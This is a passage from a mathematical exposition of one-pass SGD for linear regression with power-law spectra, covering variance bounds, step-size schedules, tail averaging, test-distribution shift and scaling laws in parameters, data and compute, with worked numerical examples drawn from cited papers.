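In the running example, the 31 head directions contribute 31 to $D$ and the infinitely many tail directions contribute 10.7, so $D$ is about 42 and the bound on the variance is $0.0042\,\sigma^2$. If we evaluate the sum over steps instead of bounding it, and include the model's prediction error, the variance is about $0.0023\,\sigma^2$, roughly a fortieth of the noise floor of the final weights.

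Noise has a larger effect when the spectrum is flatter. With $\lambda_i = i^{-1.2}$ and the same $\tau$ of 1,000, $D$ is about 540 and the bound rises to $0.054\,\sigma^2$.

### Upper and lower bounds for averaged SGD

Zou and colleagues proved that $D$ is the right measure for a general spectrum. Their upper and lower bounds on the excess risk of the averaged weights contain the same four terms, with different constant factors. Two terms are the head and tail parts of the bias. The other two are the variance from label noise and the variance from the random choice of inputs, which depends on

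$$M = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i \le k^*} (w^*_i)^2 + \sum_{i > k^*} \lambda_i (w^*_i)^2 .$$

$M$ is roughly the average excess risk during the run, and it enters the bounds just as $\sigma^2$ does. In the running example, $M$ is 0.063. The original bounds use half the squared error, and the table converts their factors to the full squared error. The constant $\alpha$ bounds the fourth moments of the inputs from above, $\beta$ bounds them from below, and $c = 1 - \eta\alpha\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$.

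| Source of error | Term | Factor in upper bound | Factor in lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the head | $\tau^{-2}\sum_{i\le k^*}(w^*_i)^2/\lambda_i$ | 4 | 1/50 |
| Bias in the tail | $\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i(w^*_i)^2$ | 4 | 1/50 |
| Random inputs | $M D/N$ | $8\alpha/c$ | $\beta/500$ |
| Label noise | $\sigma^2 D/N$ | $4/c$ | 1/25 |

The upper bound requires $\eta < 1/(\alpha\,\mathrm{tr}(H))$, and the lower bound requires at least 500 samples and Gaussian label noise independent of the inputs. For Gaussian inputs $\alpha$ is 3, so the upper bound covers step sizes up to 0.20 in the running example. Zou and colleagues give $\beta = 2$ for Gaussian inputs, but the correct value in more than one dimension is 1, because scatter in the recursion spreads from one direction to another only through the coupling term, whose coefficient is 1. The additional scatter in the second term stays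 within its own direction.

In the running example, the lower and upper bounds for label noise are $0.00017\,\sigma^2$ and $0.033\,\sigma^2$, so predicting a specific value requires the recursion or the sum over steps.

Because the bounds match for every spectrum, Zou and colleagues could compare SGD with the minimum-norm exact fit to the training data. For eigenvalues that fall as $i^{-a}$, possibly with a logarithmic factor, the excess risk of this fit goes to zero with more data only if $a$ is exactly 1 and the logarithmic factor is present. The excess risk of averaged SGD goes to zero for every $a$ above 1, because SGD stops before fitting the noise along the tail directions. They also ran simulations with 200 directions, tuning the step size and ridge penalty for each problem. Averaged SGD performed about as well as ridge regression and, in some problems, much better than the exact fit.

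### Decaying the step size

Practitioners often keep the final weights and reduce the step size in stages instead. Noise from the early, large steps then has time to decay, and the late steps are too small to add much. *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) analyses a schedule that holds the step size constant for $s$ steps and then halves it every $K$ steps, where $K$ is about $(N-s)/\log_2(N-s)$. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the label-noise variance of the final weights, both of order $\sigma^2 d/K$. The effective dimension $d$ again counts the directions that the run fits, plus a term for those that only the long constant phase reaches.

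The guarantee is weaker than the one for averaging by roughly a logarithmic factor, because $K$ replaces $N$ in the denominator. In the running example with $s = 5{,}000$, $K$ is 407 and $d$ is about 11, so $\sigma^2 d/K$ is $0.027\,\sigma^2$. The actual variance is smaller, about $0.007\,\sigma^2$, which is three times the variance of the averaged weights but less than a tenth of the constant-step floor. The schedule shortens the effective time from 1,000 to about 580, which raises the bias from 0.020 to 0.026.

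Their upper bound also requires an initial step size of about 0.005 in the running example, much smaller than stability requires. The lower bound on the variance has no such restriction. They also compare halving the step size with schedules in which it falls as a power of time. With the same initial step size and half the run at a constant step, halving is at most a constant factor worse on every problem, as long as the initial error is not too large relative to the label noise.

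### What survives when the early steps are left out

Tail averaging skips the first $s$ steps, known as the burn-in, and averages the next $N$ weight vectors. Zou and colleagues could not establish how this affects the variance caused by random inputs. Their upper bound includes the full initial error along the head directions, as if the burn-in had not reduced its effect, while their lower bound leaves that error out. They conjectured that the upper bound was too high.

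Zhao, Li and Gu proved in *Settling the Burn-in Gap* (November 2026) that both bounds were loose. While SGD is still correcting the head, random inputs spread some of the head's error across all directions, as in the two-direction example. Error that lands in fast directions decays exponentially during the burn-in, which the old upper bound doesn't account for. The old lower bound omits the error that lands in slow directions, which is still there when averaging begins.

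One of their examples shows how large the omission can be. It uses the same eigenvalues as the two-direction problem above, 1 and 0.01, with $\eta = 0.05$, 500 burn-in steps and 500 averaged steps. The initial error is again only along direction 1, and there is no label noise. The old lower bound is about $10^{-27}$, because it includes only the direct decay of direction 1. The new one is $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, and the recursion gives an actual excess risk of about $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$, nearly all of it along direction 2.

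For a burn-in about as long as the averaging window, the corrected variance due to random inputs has two parts. The slow directions contribute

$$M \cdot \frac{\tau^2}{N}\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i^2 ,$$

where $\tau$ is now the effective time of the averaging window, and the burn-in does not reduce this part. The fast directions contribute a part proportional to $k^*/N$, in which the head's initial error does decay with the length of the burn-in. The label-noise term remains of order $\sigma^2 D/N$.

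The spectrum determines which of the old bounds was further off. If SGD has fitted every direction by the end of the window, the old upper bound is far too high because no slow directions remain. Under a power law with infinitely many directions, the tail always supplies a fixed share of $D$, about $1/(2a)$, or a quarter for $a = 2$. The undamped part is therefore of the same order as the old upper bound, so that bound was right up to a constant and only the lower bound needed a new term. In the running example, this variance is far smaller than the bias. It matters when labels are almost free of noise and the target lies in the first few directions, where the bias vanishes quickly.

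The new bounds match only if the error spread by random inputs does not amplify itself too much over the run, a condition similar to $S < 1$. For power-law spectra with $a > 1$, a sufficiently small constant step size guarantees this for runs of any length. For arbitrary spectra, Zhao and colleagues' guarantee requires a step size inversely proportional to the square root of the run length.

They also show that some such condition is unavoidable. Consider a single direction of variance 1 and two input distributions with fourth moments 2 and 3. Both satisfy the assumptions with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The squared error shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2\eta + 2\eta^2$ per step for the first and $1 - 2\eta + 3\eta^2$ for the second, so the ratio of their errors grows exponentially with the length of the burn-in. No formula based only on the covariance, the initial error, the step size, $\alpha$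 and $\beta$ can be accurate for both.

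## Test error after one pass over the data

In one pass with one example per step, $N$ samples give $N$ steps, so with a constant step size the only setting left to choose is $\eta$. It fixes the effective time $\tau = \eta N$. A longer effective time lets SGD fit more directions, which lowers the bias, but every fitted direction also collects label noise. For the average of the weights over the run, the two parts add up to

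$$\text{excess risk} \;\approx\; (\eta N)^{-(b-1)/a} \;+\; \frac{\sigma^2\,(\eta N)^{1/a}}{N},$$

up to constant factors. The second term is $\sigma^2 D/N$, with the effective dimension $D$ at its power-law value. It does not describe the final weights of a run with a constant step size, which keep their noise floor however many samples arrive.

### The best step size

Fitting direction $i$ removes its signal $i^{-b}$ from the bias and adds about $\sigma^2/N$ to the variance. It is therefore worth fitting directions up to index $(N/\sigma^2)^{1/b}$, where the signal has fallen to the price of one coefficient. The cutoff is about $\tau^{1/a}$, so SGD stops in the right place when

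$$\tau \approx \left(\frac{N}{\sigma^2}\right)^{a/b}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \text{excess risk} \approx \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)^{(b-1)/b}.$$

Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the same exponents. It also shows that at the best step size the variance is $b-1$ times the bias.

This effective time requires a step size $\eta = \tau/N$, which scales as $N^{a/b-1}$. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the best step size shrinks as the data set grows, and stability does not limit it. If $b = a$, the best step size is constant. If $b$ is smaller than $a$, it would have to grow with $N$, but the largest stable step size is a constant for any power law with $a > 1$, so the best remaining choice is to keep $\eta$ near that constant. The run then ends before it has fitted all the directions worth fitting, and the excess risk falls only as $N^{-(b-1)/a}$.

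### Three targets

For $a = 2$ and averaged weights, summing over directions gives a variance of about $0.69\,\sigma^2\sqrt{\tau}/N$. The bias is about $1.88\,\tau^{-1/4}$ for $b = 1.5$, $0.98\,\tau^{-1/2}$ for $b = 2$ and $0.69\,\tau^{-1}$ for $b = 3$. The table uses $\sigma^2 = 1$ and caps the step size at 0.152, which is 1/4 divided by the total variance of the data.

| $b$ | Directions worth fitting, $N = 10^4$ | Best $\eta$ without the cap | $\eta$ used | Bias | Variance | Excess risk, $N = 10^4$ | Excess risk, $N = 10^6$ |
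|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 464 | 32 | 0.152 | 0.30 | 0.0027 | 0.30 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.152 | 0.025 | 0.0027 | 0.028 | 0.0028 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.0009 | 0.0019 | 0.0028 | 0.00013 |

At the capped step size, the cutoff after 10,000 steps is 38. For $b = 3$, 38 directions are more than enough, so a smaller step size is better. For $b = 1.5$, the run reaches only 38 of the 464 useful directions, and the bias is more than a hundred times the variance. Using a hundred times as many samples reduces the excess risk by a factor of 3.2 for $b = 1.5$, 10 for $b = 2$, and 22 for $b = 3$.

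The case $b = a = 2$ lies on the boundary, so constants determine whether the best step size is below the cap. The formula gives a best step size of $1.4/\sigma^2$, which is below the cap only if the noise variance exceeds about 9. With less noise, the cap keeps the effective time below its best value.

When the best step size is stable, it does not need precise tuning. For $b = 3$, halving or doubling it raises the excess risk by only 11 to 14 per cent, because the bias and the variance move in opposite directions.

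### What is proved about the regimes

Dieuleveut and Bach derived these regimes by proving an upper bound on the excess risk of averaged SGD, with a bias term, a variance term and explicit constants, and then choosing the constant step size that minimises it. For $b$ between $a$ and $2a+1$, the rate $N^{-(b-1)/b}$ is minimax optimal, meaning that no method using $N$ samples can guarantee a faster rate for all problems with these exponents. For $b$ below $a$, their bound is $N^{-(b-1)/a}$.

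Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which shows that SGD can be this slow. When $b < a$, for every sample size $N \ge 100$ there is a problem with these exponents on which every step size up to the cap gives an excess risk of at least order $N^{-(b-1)/a}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The bias of averaged weights saturates at the upper limit $b = 2a+1$. For larger $b$, the best rate stays at $N^{-2a/(2a+1)}$ unless the average leaves out the early weights.

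The exponents estimated earlier for image data fall on both sides of the boundary $a = b$. With the RBF kernel, CIFAR-10 has $a = 1.16$ and $b = 1.23$, so one pass can just reach the optimal rate, and halving the excess risk takes about 40 times as many samples. With the polynomial kernel, $a = 1.51$ and $b = 1.21$, so one pass is bias-limited, and halving the excess risk takes 140 times as many samples, the same as halving the bias. MNIST ($a = 1.5$, $b = 2.5$) and FashionMNIST ($a = 1.28$, $b = 1.72$) are well inside the regime where the step size should shrink with $N$. Among kernels that share the same eigenvectors, Dieuleveut and Bach recommend choosing one whose $a$ is below $b$ but not below $(b-1)/2$.

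### Labels without noise

If the labels contain no noise, the term $\sigma^2(\eta N)^{1/a}/N$ disappears. There is then no reason to shrink the step size or average the weights, and the remaining difficulty is the scatter caused by the random choice of inputs. In *Last iterate convergence of SGD for Least-Squares in the Interpolation regime*, Varre, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion proved that the test error of the final weights of SGD with a constant step size falls as $N^{-(b-1)/a}$ when $b \le 2a$, the same rate as with exact gradients. For larger $b$, the scatter left over from early training dominates the error, and the rate stays at $N^{-(2-1/a)}$.

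For $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, halving the excess risk takes twice as many samples without noise and 2.8 times as many with noise. For $b = 1.5$, noise doesn't change the rate because the bias dominates. Varre and colleagues tested the case $a = 2$, $b = 3$ on 300 Gaussian directions. The error of both the final and the averaged weights fell as $1/N$, as predicted, and was slightly lower for the final weights. Once SGD began to fit the last direction, the error of the final weights fell exponentially, while that of the averaged weights kept falling as a power law.

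Small amounts of noise have little visible effect on test error until the number of samples is large. With $b = 3$, $\eta = 0.152$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the variance of the averaged weights overtakes their bias only after about 3 million samples. A learning curve measured on fewer samples would look noise-free, and extrapolating it would underestimate the test error.

When $b < a$, the noise-free rate of SGD is also suboptimal. Varre and colleagues note that a truncated form of kernel ridge regression achieves a strictly better rate, and they ask whether acceleration or several passes over the data could close the gap.

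### Stopping early as a ridge penalty

Ridge regression with a penalty of $1/\tau$ fits nearly the same directions as SGD with effective time $\tau$. Dieuleveut and Bach's bound for averaged SGD becomes the usual bound for ridge regression when the penalty is $1/(\eta N)$. A smaller step size or a shorter run therefore acts like a larger penalty.

The correspondence also explains the bias-limited regime. Because $\eta$ cannot exceed a constant, one pass cannot correspond to a penalty much smaller than $1/N$. When $b < a$, the best penalty is of order $N^{-a/b}$, which is smaller than $1/N$. In the example with $b = 1.5$ and 10,000 samples, one pass corresponds to a penalty of $6.6 \times 10^{-4}$, about 200 times larger than the best one. Ridge regression can use the smaller penalty directly, and batch gradient descent can match it by running longer.

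### Ridge regression, gradient descent and SGD compared

Rates for classes of problems don't show whether one method is better on each particular problem, so Wu and colleagues compare the methods problem by problem. One method dominates another on a set of problems if its excess risk is never more than a constant factor larger and is sometimes smaller by a power of $N$. Their problems are well specified, meaning the average label for a given input is a linear function of that input. The input's coordinates along the covariance eigenvectors are independent and have light tails, and the signal is at most a constant multiple of the noise.

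The exponents for power-law problems show where each method falls short. The SGD entry holds up to logarithmic factors and applies to the final weights when the step size is repeatedly halved.

| Method | $b < a$ | $a \le b \le 2a+1$ | $b > 2a+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | $(b-1)/b$ | $(b-1)/b$ | $2a/(2a+1)$ |
| One-pass SGD | $(b-1)/a$ | $(b-1)/b$ | $(b-1)/b$ |
| Batch gradient descent, stopped at the best time | $(b-1)/b$ | $(b-1)/b$ | $(b-1)/b$ |

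On all the problems covered, gradient descent can match ridge regression up to a constant factor in error, for any ridge penalty, if it is stopped at a time of roughly one over the penalty. Its advantage in the last column comes from the leading directions. Along each of these, ridge regression keeps a fraction of the error that shrinks only in proportion to the penalty, while gradient descent removes the error exponentially fast. Ali and colleagues had earlier proved a factor of 1.69, but for prediction error their result required true weights with no preferred direction. Wu and colleagues remove this restriction but do not compute their constant.

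Neither gradient descent nor SGD is better on every problem. Gradient descent does better when $b$ is below $a$, because it can take more than $N$ steps. SGD does better on a problem that Wu and colleagues constructed, in which the label depends on a single direction with variance $N^{-0.9}$. At least $N^2$ irrelevant directions, each with a tiny variance, have a total variance of about 1. Each example therefore has a nearly unique combination of irrelevant directions, which gradient descent can use to fit part of its label. This acts like a permanent ridge penalty of about $1/N$, which shrinks the one useful weight by a relative amount of $N^{-0.1}$ even if gradient descent runs forever, so its excess risk is at least of order $N^{-0.2}$. SGD uses each combination only once. Its error along the useful direction decays exponentially, and its excess risk is of order $\log N/N$.

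This separation is asymptotic. With the step-halving schedule in the theorem, the bias of SGD is about $\exp(-N^{0.1}/\log N)$, which drops below $N^{-0.2}$ only at around $10^{30}$ samples.

Benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well, also requires spectra like this one. Wu and colleagues exclude such spectra by requiring that, for every threshold, the sum of the eigenvalues below it, divided by the threshold, is at most a constant times the number of eigenvalues above it. Under this condition, one pass of SGD is never better than well-stopped gradient descent by more than a constant factor, whatever the true weights are. The result applies to the data considered here because a power law satisfies the condition with the constant $1/(a-1)$, which grows as $a$ approaches 1 and is already 5 at $a = 1.2$.

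### Step-size schedules

*Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) and *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both solve for the step-size schedule that minimises the excess risk of this linear model when a run keeps only the final weights. Their solutions agree.

A step of size $\eta$ adds noise in proportion to $\eta^2$, and a share of it proportional to $\chi^{-(2-1/a)}$ remains at the end if the later steps provide an effective time $\chi$. Li and colleagues fix the total effective time $\tau$ and minimise the noise with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The best step size is proportional to $\chi^{1-1/(2a)}$. Because $\chi$ itself shrinks at the rate $\eta$, this translates into

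$$\eta(t) \propto \left(1 - \frac{t}{N}\right)^{2a-1}.$$

The remaining noise is then of order $\sigma^2\tau^{1/a}/N$, as it is for averaged weights, so the trade-off with the bias is also the same. If $b > a$, the schedule decays in this way from the start, with an initial step size proportional to $N^{a/b-1}$, and reaches the optimal rate $N^{-(b-1)/b}$.

If $b$ is below $a$, the formula would again give steps larger than stability allows. The best schedule then holds the largest stable step size for most of the run and applies the same decay at the end. This final phase is a fraction of the run proportional to $N^{-(a-b)/(2a-1)}$, which is $N^{-1/6}$ for $a = 2$ and $b = 1.5$. The rate is $N^{-(b-1)/a}$, and Li and colleagues prove that no schedule with bounded steps can guarantee a better one in a single pass.

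Bordelon and Mori checked the exponents by numerically optimising the exact recursion for the squared errors with 500 directions. For $b = 3.5$ and $a = 2$, the fitted exponent was 0.71 with the optimal schedule and 0.56 with the best constant step size. For $a = 5$, they were 0.5 and 0.33. All four fitted exponents match the formulas.

In the running example with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 10,000 samples, the best constant step size for the final weights is 0.024, which gives an excess risk of about 0.060. Starting the step size at 0.152 and decaying it as $(1-t/N)^3$ lowers the excess risk to about 0.037. Holding the step size at 0.152 for the first half of the pass and applying the cubic decay over the second half lowers the excess risk to about 0.028, the same as averaging the weights from all steps at a constant step size of 0.152.

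The exact shape of the schedule matters little for the rate. Li and colleagues prove that any schedule defined over the fraction of the run completed reaches the best rate, once its peak is tuned, if it ends like $(1-t/N)^p$ with $p$ above $a-1$. Bordelon and Mori find the same condition. Linear decay has $p = 1$ and suffices for $a$ below 2. Cosine decay, which follows half a cosine wave down to zero, has $p = 2$ and suffices for $a$ below 3. Both suffice for the image kernels above, where $a$ is at most 1.51. When $p$ is too small, noise from the last steps dominates, and for larger $b$ the rate is that of a problem with $a$ replaced by $p+1$. In simulations with $a = b = 5$, Li and colleagues found that a decay with $p = 4.2$ followed the optimal rate, with an exponent of 0.8, while cosine decay followed the slower rate, with an exponent of 0.71.

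Both groups looked for the two regimes in neural networks. Bordelon and Mori trained a ResNet on CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. With a decaying schedule, the best initial step size stayed about the same for runs of different length, as it does when $b$ is below $a$. For a language model with 125 million parameters, the best initial step size fell with the length of the run, as it does when $b$ is above $a$, but that model used the Adam optimiser, which the theory does not cover. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the same photographs with two sets of labels. With 100 classes, the best run decayed the step size over the last 40 per cent of the steps after a short warm-up. With two classes, animals and non-animals, the best run started decaying it immediately after the warm-up.

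These results go in the predicted direction, but neither group measured $a$ and $b$ for its networks. They inferred the regime either from the behaviour the theory is supposed to explain or from a judgement about which task is harder.

### When the stopping time is unknown

The optimal schedules depend on $N$, so using them requires knowing in advance when training will end. Li and colleagues prove that if a schedule's shape is fixed in absolute steps and never increases, the test error of the final weights cannot fall faster than $N^{-(b-1)/(a+b-1)}$, even if the schedule's overall scale is tuned separately for each $N$. This is no better than a constant step size. The last step size of such a schedule, $t^{-\gamma}$ for example, is of order $\tau/N$, and it leaves a proportional amount of noise in the final weights. A schedule that reaches zero at the end of training leaves noise of order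 $\tau^{1/a}/N$.

Averaging the weights avoids the problem, because it removes noise without reducing the step size at the end. *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) analyses the step size $\eta_t \propto t^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma = 1 - a/b$, for $a < b \le 2a$. For every $t$, the effective time after $t$ steps is then proportional to $t^{a/b}$, which is the best value for a data set of size $t$. Averaging the weights over a late stretch that grows with the length of the run gives the optimal rate $N^{-(b-1)/b}$ up to logarithmic factors. For $b \le a$, a constant step size with averaging works at every stopping time. Dieuleveut and Bach had earlier obtained the same decay and rate by averaging the weights over the whole run, for $a < b < 2a$.

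The exponents for $a = 2$ summarise the options.

| Step size | Weights used | Must know $N$ | $b = 1.5$ | $b = 2$ | $b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | final | yes | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Optimal schedule | final | yes | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Best constant | averaged | only if $b > a$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $t^{-\gamma}$, constant if $b \le a$ | averaged | no | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Meterez and colleagues also trained language models with 150 and 300 million parameters. They tuned a separate cosine schedule for each of several training lengths, up to 32 times the amount of text usually recommended for the smaller model and 16 times for the larger. A single run with averaged weights and either a constant step size or one falling as $1/\sqrt{t}$ came close to all of these tuned runs at its intermediate checkpoints. They chose that run after seeing all the results, which favours it.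 In a stricter test, they fixed the settings at four times the recommended amount, and the run still stayed close to the tuned schedules up to the longest length and was noticeably worse only at the shortest.

### A changed test distribution

So far the test inputs have come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Suppose that the test inputs have variance $\mu_i$ along direction $i$ instead of $\lambda_i$, while the true weights stay the same. Training does not change, so SGD leaves the same weight errors, but the test risk weights them differently. The bias becomes

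$$\sum_i \mu_i\,(w^*_i)^2\,(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2N}.$$

The training eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ determine what SGD has fitted, and the test variances $\mu_i$ determine how much the rest matters.

The table shows the bias under three test distributions for the running example (all true weights equal to 1, $\tau = 1{,}000$), restricted to the first 100 directions. The middle row is the training distribution.

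| Test variance along direction $i$ | Bias before training | Bias after 10,000 steps | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i^{-3}$ | 1.20 | 0.0002 | 0.02% |
| $i^{-2}$ | 1.63 | 0.0105 | 0.6% |
| $i^{-1}$ | 5.19 | 0.62 | 12% |

The same weights leave 0.6 per cent of the initial error on data like the training data, and 12 per cent on data whose variance falls as $i^{-1}$. The absolute bias is almost 60 times as large on the second distribution. The weights have large errors in the directions beyond the cutoff of 31, which hardly affected the error on the training distribution but matter more here because those directions carry much more of the variance. These errors matter less when the test variance is more concentrated in the leading directions than the training variance.

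The error from noise changes far less. At a constant step size, the final weights scatter by nearly the same amount along every fitted direction, so this error grows roughly in proportion to the total test variance, from $0.08\,\sigma^2$ to $0.23\,\sigma^2$. A flatter test distribution therefore favours a longer effective time. Using ten times as many samples at the same step size reduces the share of the initial error left in the last row from 12 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

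If $\mu_i$ falls as $i^{-c}$, summing the error over the directions not yet fitted shows that the bias falls as $\tau^{-(b+c-a-1)/a}$, provided that $b + c - a$ exceeds 1. In the example with $c = 1$, $b + c - a$ equals 1, so the test error would be infinite at every stage of training if there were infinitely many directions. The example is therefore limited to 100 directions.

The calculation assumes that the test inputs have the same covariance eigenvectors as the training inputs. If they do not, the test error is no longer a sum of separate errors along each direction, and computing it requires the full quadratic form $(w - w^*)^\top H_{\text{test}}\,(w - w^*)$. The calculation also assumes that the label depends linearly on the inputs. Otherwise the best linear predictor differs between the two distributions, and training longer brings SGD closer to weights that are wrong for the test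 distribution.

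## Dividing a budget between steps, data and parameters

So far the model has had one weight for every direction of the inputs. Real models have a limited number of parameters, and each additional parameter adds computation to every training step. With a fixed amount of data or computation, we have to choose how large to make the model and how long to train it.

### A model with $M$ parameters

To give linear regression a model size, Lin and colleagues multiply each input $x$ by a fixed random matrix $S$ with $M$ rows, whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance $1/M$. The model predicts $v \cdot Sx$, where $v$ holds the $M$ trained weights. Its weights on the original inputs are $S^\top v$, a combination of $M$ fixed random vectors, so it can represent only about $M$ of the infinitely many directions.

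The projection preserves the power law. Lin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the $j$-th eigenvalue of the projected covariance is within a constant factor of $j^{-a}$ for every $j$ up to $M$, where the list ends. The model misses roughly the signal beyond direction $M$:

$$\sum_{i > M} i^{-b} \approx \frac{M^{-(b-1)}}{b-1}.$$

This approximation error is the lowest excess risk the model can reach with any amount of training. It scales as $M^{-(b-1)}$ when $b < a+1$. Doubling the number of parameters halves it for $b = 2$ and lowers it by 29 per cent for $b = 1.5$.

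A random projection to $M$ features leaves more error than keeping the first $M$ directions, because each projected feature also contains some of the tail. In the running example with $M = 100$, keeping the first 100 directions would leave an error of 0.010, while random-matrix theory gives 0.024 for the random projection. The ratio of the two errors stays near 2.5 for larger models.

### When more training is wasted

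After an effective time $\tau$, SGD has fitted about $\tau^{1/a}$ directions. It has fitted all $M$ directions at $\tau \approx M^a$. For $M = 100$ and $a = 2$, that is $\tau = 10{,}000$, or 100,000 steps at $\eta = 0.1$.

The table shows the bias in the running example for a model that keeps the first 100 directions. Bordelon and Mori use this simpler form of projection.

| Steps | Left in the first 100 directions | Signal beyond them | Total | Total with unlimited parameters |
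|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 0.0105 | 0.010 | 0.0204 | 0.0198 |
| 100,000 | 0.0003 | 0.010 | 0.0102 | 0.0063 |
| 1,000,000 | below $10^{-11}$ | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |

Up to 10,000 steps, the small model does almost as well as an unlimited one. At 100,000 steps it is within 3 per cent of its floor, so the next 900,000 steps improve it by at most 3 per cent.

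The missing directions also add noise. The model cannot predict the part of the label that depends on them, so Bordelon and Mori add the approximation error to the label-noise variance. With 100 parameters, this adds 0.010, which matters only when the labels are nearly noise-free.

### One formula for data and parameters

Lin and colleagues proved how the test error depends on both $M$ and the number of samples $N$ in one-pass SGD. Their inputs are Gaussian, the average label is linear in the input, the noise variance is 1, and $b$ lies between 1 and $a+1$. Up to constant factors, the expected excess risk is

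$$M^{-(b-1)} + (\eta N)^{-(b-1)/a} + \frac{\min\{M,\ (\eta N)^{1/a}\}}{N}.$$

The three terms are the approximation error, the bias and the variance. The result holds for every $M$ and $N$. It applies to averaged weights with a constant step size, where $N$ is the number of samples, and to the final weights of a run that repeatedly halves its step size, where $N$ is replaced by $N/\log N$.

The variance grows with $M$, as statistics textbooks lead one to expect. Yet two falling power laws, one in model size and one in data, usually describe the measured test error of large neural networks well. Lin and colleagues explain the missing variance term by counting the directions that SGD fits, $k = \min(M, (\eta N)^{1/a})$. The approximation error and the bias together are about $k^{-(b-1)}$, and the variance is $k/N$. Because stability limits $\eta$ to a constant, $N$ is at least about $k^a$,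 so the variance is at most about $k^{-(a-1)}$. If $b \le a$, this bound is no larger than $k^{-(b-1)}$ for any model size.

At $b = a$, their formula gives the variance of a large model the same exponent in $N$ as the bias, although they describe the variance as being of strictly higher order. The variance therefore changes the size of the error but not its exponent. In the running example, with averaged weights, $\eta = 0.152$, 10,000 samples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is about a tenth of the bias.

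If $b$ is above $a$, the variance stays small only if the step size shrinks with $N$, as with a model of unlimited size. With the best step size, the excess risk is again a sum of two power laws, $M^{-(b-1)} + N^{-(b-1)/b}$. When $M$ is below $N^{1/b}$, the model's size already limits the variance, and any step size between about $M^a/N$ and a constant gives the best order of excess risk.

Lin and colleagues tested the law on simulated data with $b = a$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, averaging each point over 1,000 random draws of the true weights and the projection. They fitted a constant plus two power laws to the risk.

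| Spectrum | Directions simulated | Exponent of $M$, fitted | Predicted | Exponent of $N$, fitted | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1.5$ | 20,000 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| $a = 2$ | 2,000 | 1.07 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

The data exponents agree closely with the theory. Both model-size exponents are slightly higher than predicted, probably because the simulation has finitely many directions and the theory assumes infinitely many. The simulation leaves out the signal beyond its last direction, so the approximation error falls a little faster with $M$.

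In the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted the same two-term formula to language models and found exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. A later reanalysis found 0.35 and 0.37. If these exponents were $b - 1$ and $(b-1)/a$, the first pair would give $a = 1.21$ and the second would give $a = 0.95$, and the second value is below the range of the theorem. Exponents fitted to loss values are therefore a poor way to estimate the spectrum.

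### A fixed amount of computation

A training step on one example takes compute proportional to $M$, so a run of $N$ steps takes about $C = MN$. For a fixed $C$, a large model gets few steps, while extra steps stop helping a small model once it has fitted every direction it can represent. The table shows this tradeoff for the running example with $C = 10^6$, no noise and the first $M$ directions kept.

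| Parameters $M$ | Steps $N$ | Approximation error | Bias in the first $M$ directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33,333 | 0.0328 | below 0.0001 | 0.0328 |
| 70 | 14,286 | 0.0142 | 0.0047 | 0.0189 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0105 | 0.0204 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0231 | 0.0281 |

The best model has about 70 parameters, but the minimum is flat, and 100 parameters are only 8 per cent worse.

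For $b \le a$, balancing the approximation error against the bias gives $N \approx M^a$, so

$$M \propto C^{1/(a+1)}, \qquad N \propto C^{a/(a+1)}, \qquad \text{excess risk} \propto C^{-(b-1)/(a+1)}.$$

In the running example, a thousandfold increase in computation should go into ten times as many parameters and a hundred times as many steps, which lowers the error tenfold. For $b$ between $a$ and $a+1$, label noise makes longer effective times less useful. Lin and colleagues then recommend $M \propto C^{1/(b+1)}$ and a step size that shrinks as $C$ grows, which gives an excess risk of order $C^{-(b-1)/(b+1)}$. Bordelon and Mori derive the same allocations for their optimal step-size schedules, and their simulations with $(a, b) = (1.5, 2)$ and $(2, 1.5)$ agree with this result.

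### What limits the loss when labels are noise-free

Paquette and colleagues study the same random projection with exact labels and a constant step size, over a wider range of exponents. The loss curve they obtain from the Volterra equation has four terms. Two are the approximation error and the bias. The third is the scatter left over from early SGD steps, which falls as $\tau^{-(2-1/a)}$, and the fourth is a new term that comes from the projection itself.

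They call the fourth term distorted features. A random projection does not keep the leading directions separate, so a small part of their signal ends up along every projected direction, including the slow ones. For $a > 1$, projected direction $j$ receives an amount proportional to $j^{-a}/M$. Summing over the directions that SGD has not yet fitted gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j > \tau^{1/a}} j^{-a} \propto \frac{\tau^{-(1-1/a)}}{M}.$$

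If $b$ is below $a+1$, the misplaced part of the leading signal contributes less error than the bias throughout training. If $b$ is larger, the target is so concentrated in the leading directions that the bias vanishes quickly and the misplaced part remains. The approximation error then also falls only as $M^{-a}$, however large $b$ is.

For each budget, Paquette and colleagues find the model size with the lowest loss. They group the results into phases according to which two terms balance at that size. For $a > 1$ there are three phases.

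| Condition | Main limit on the loss | Best model size | Loss at the best size |
|---|---|---|---|
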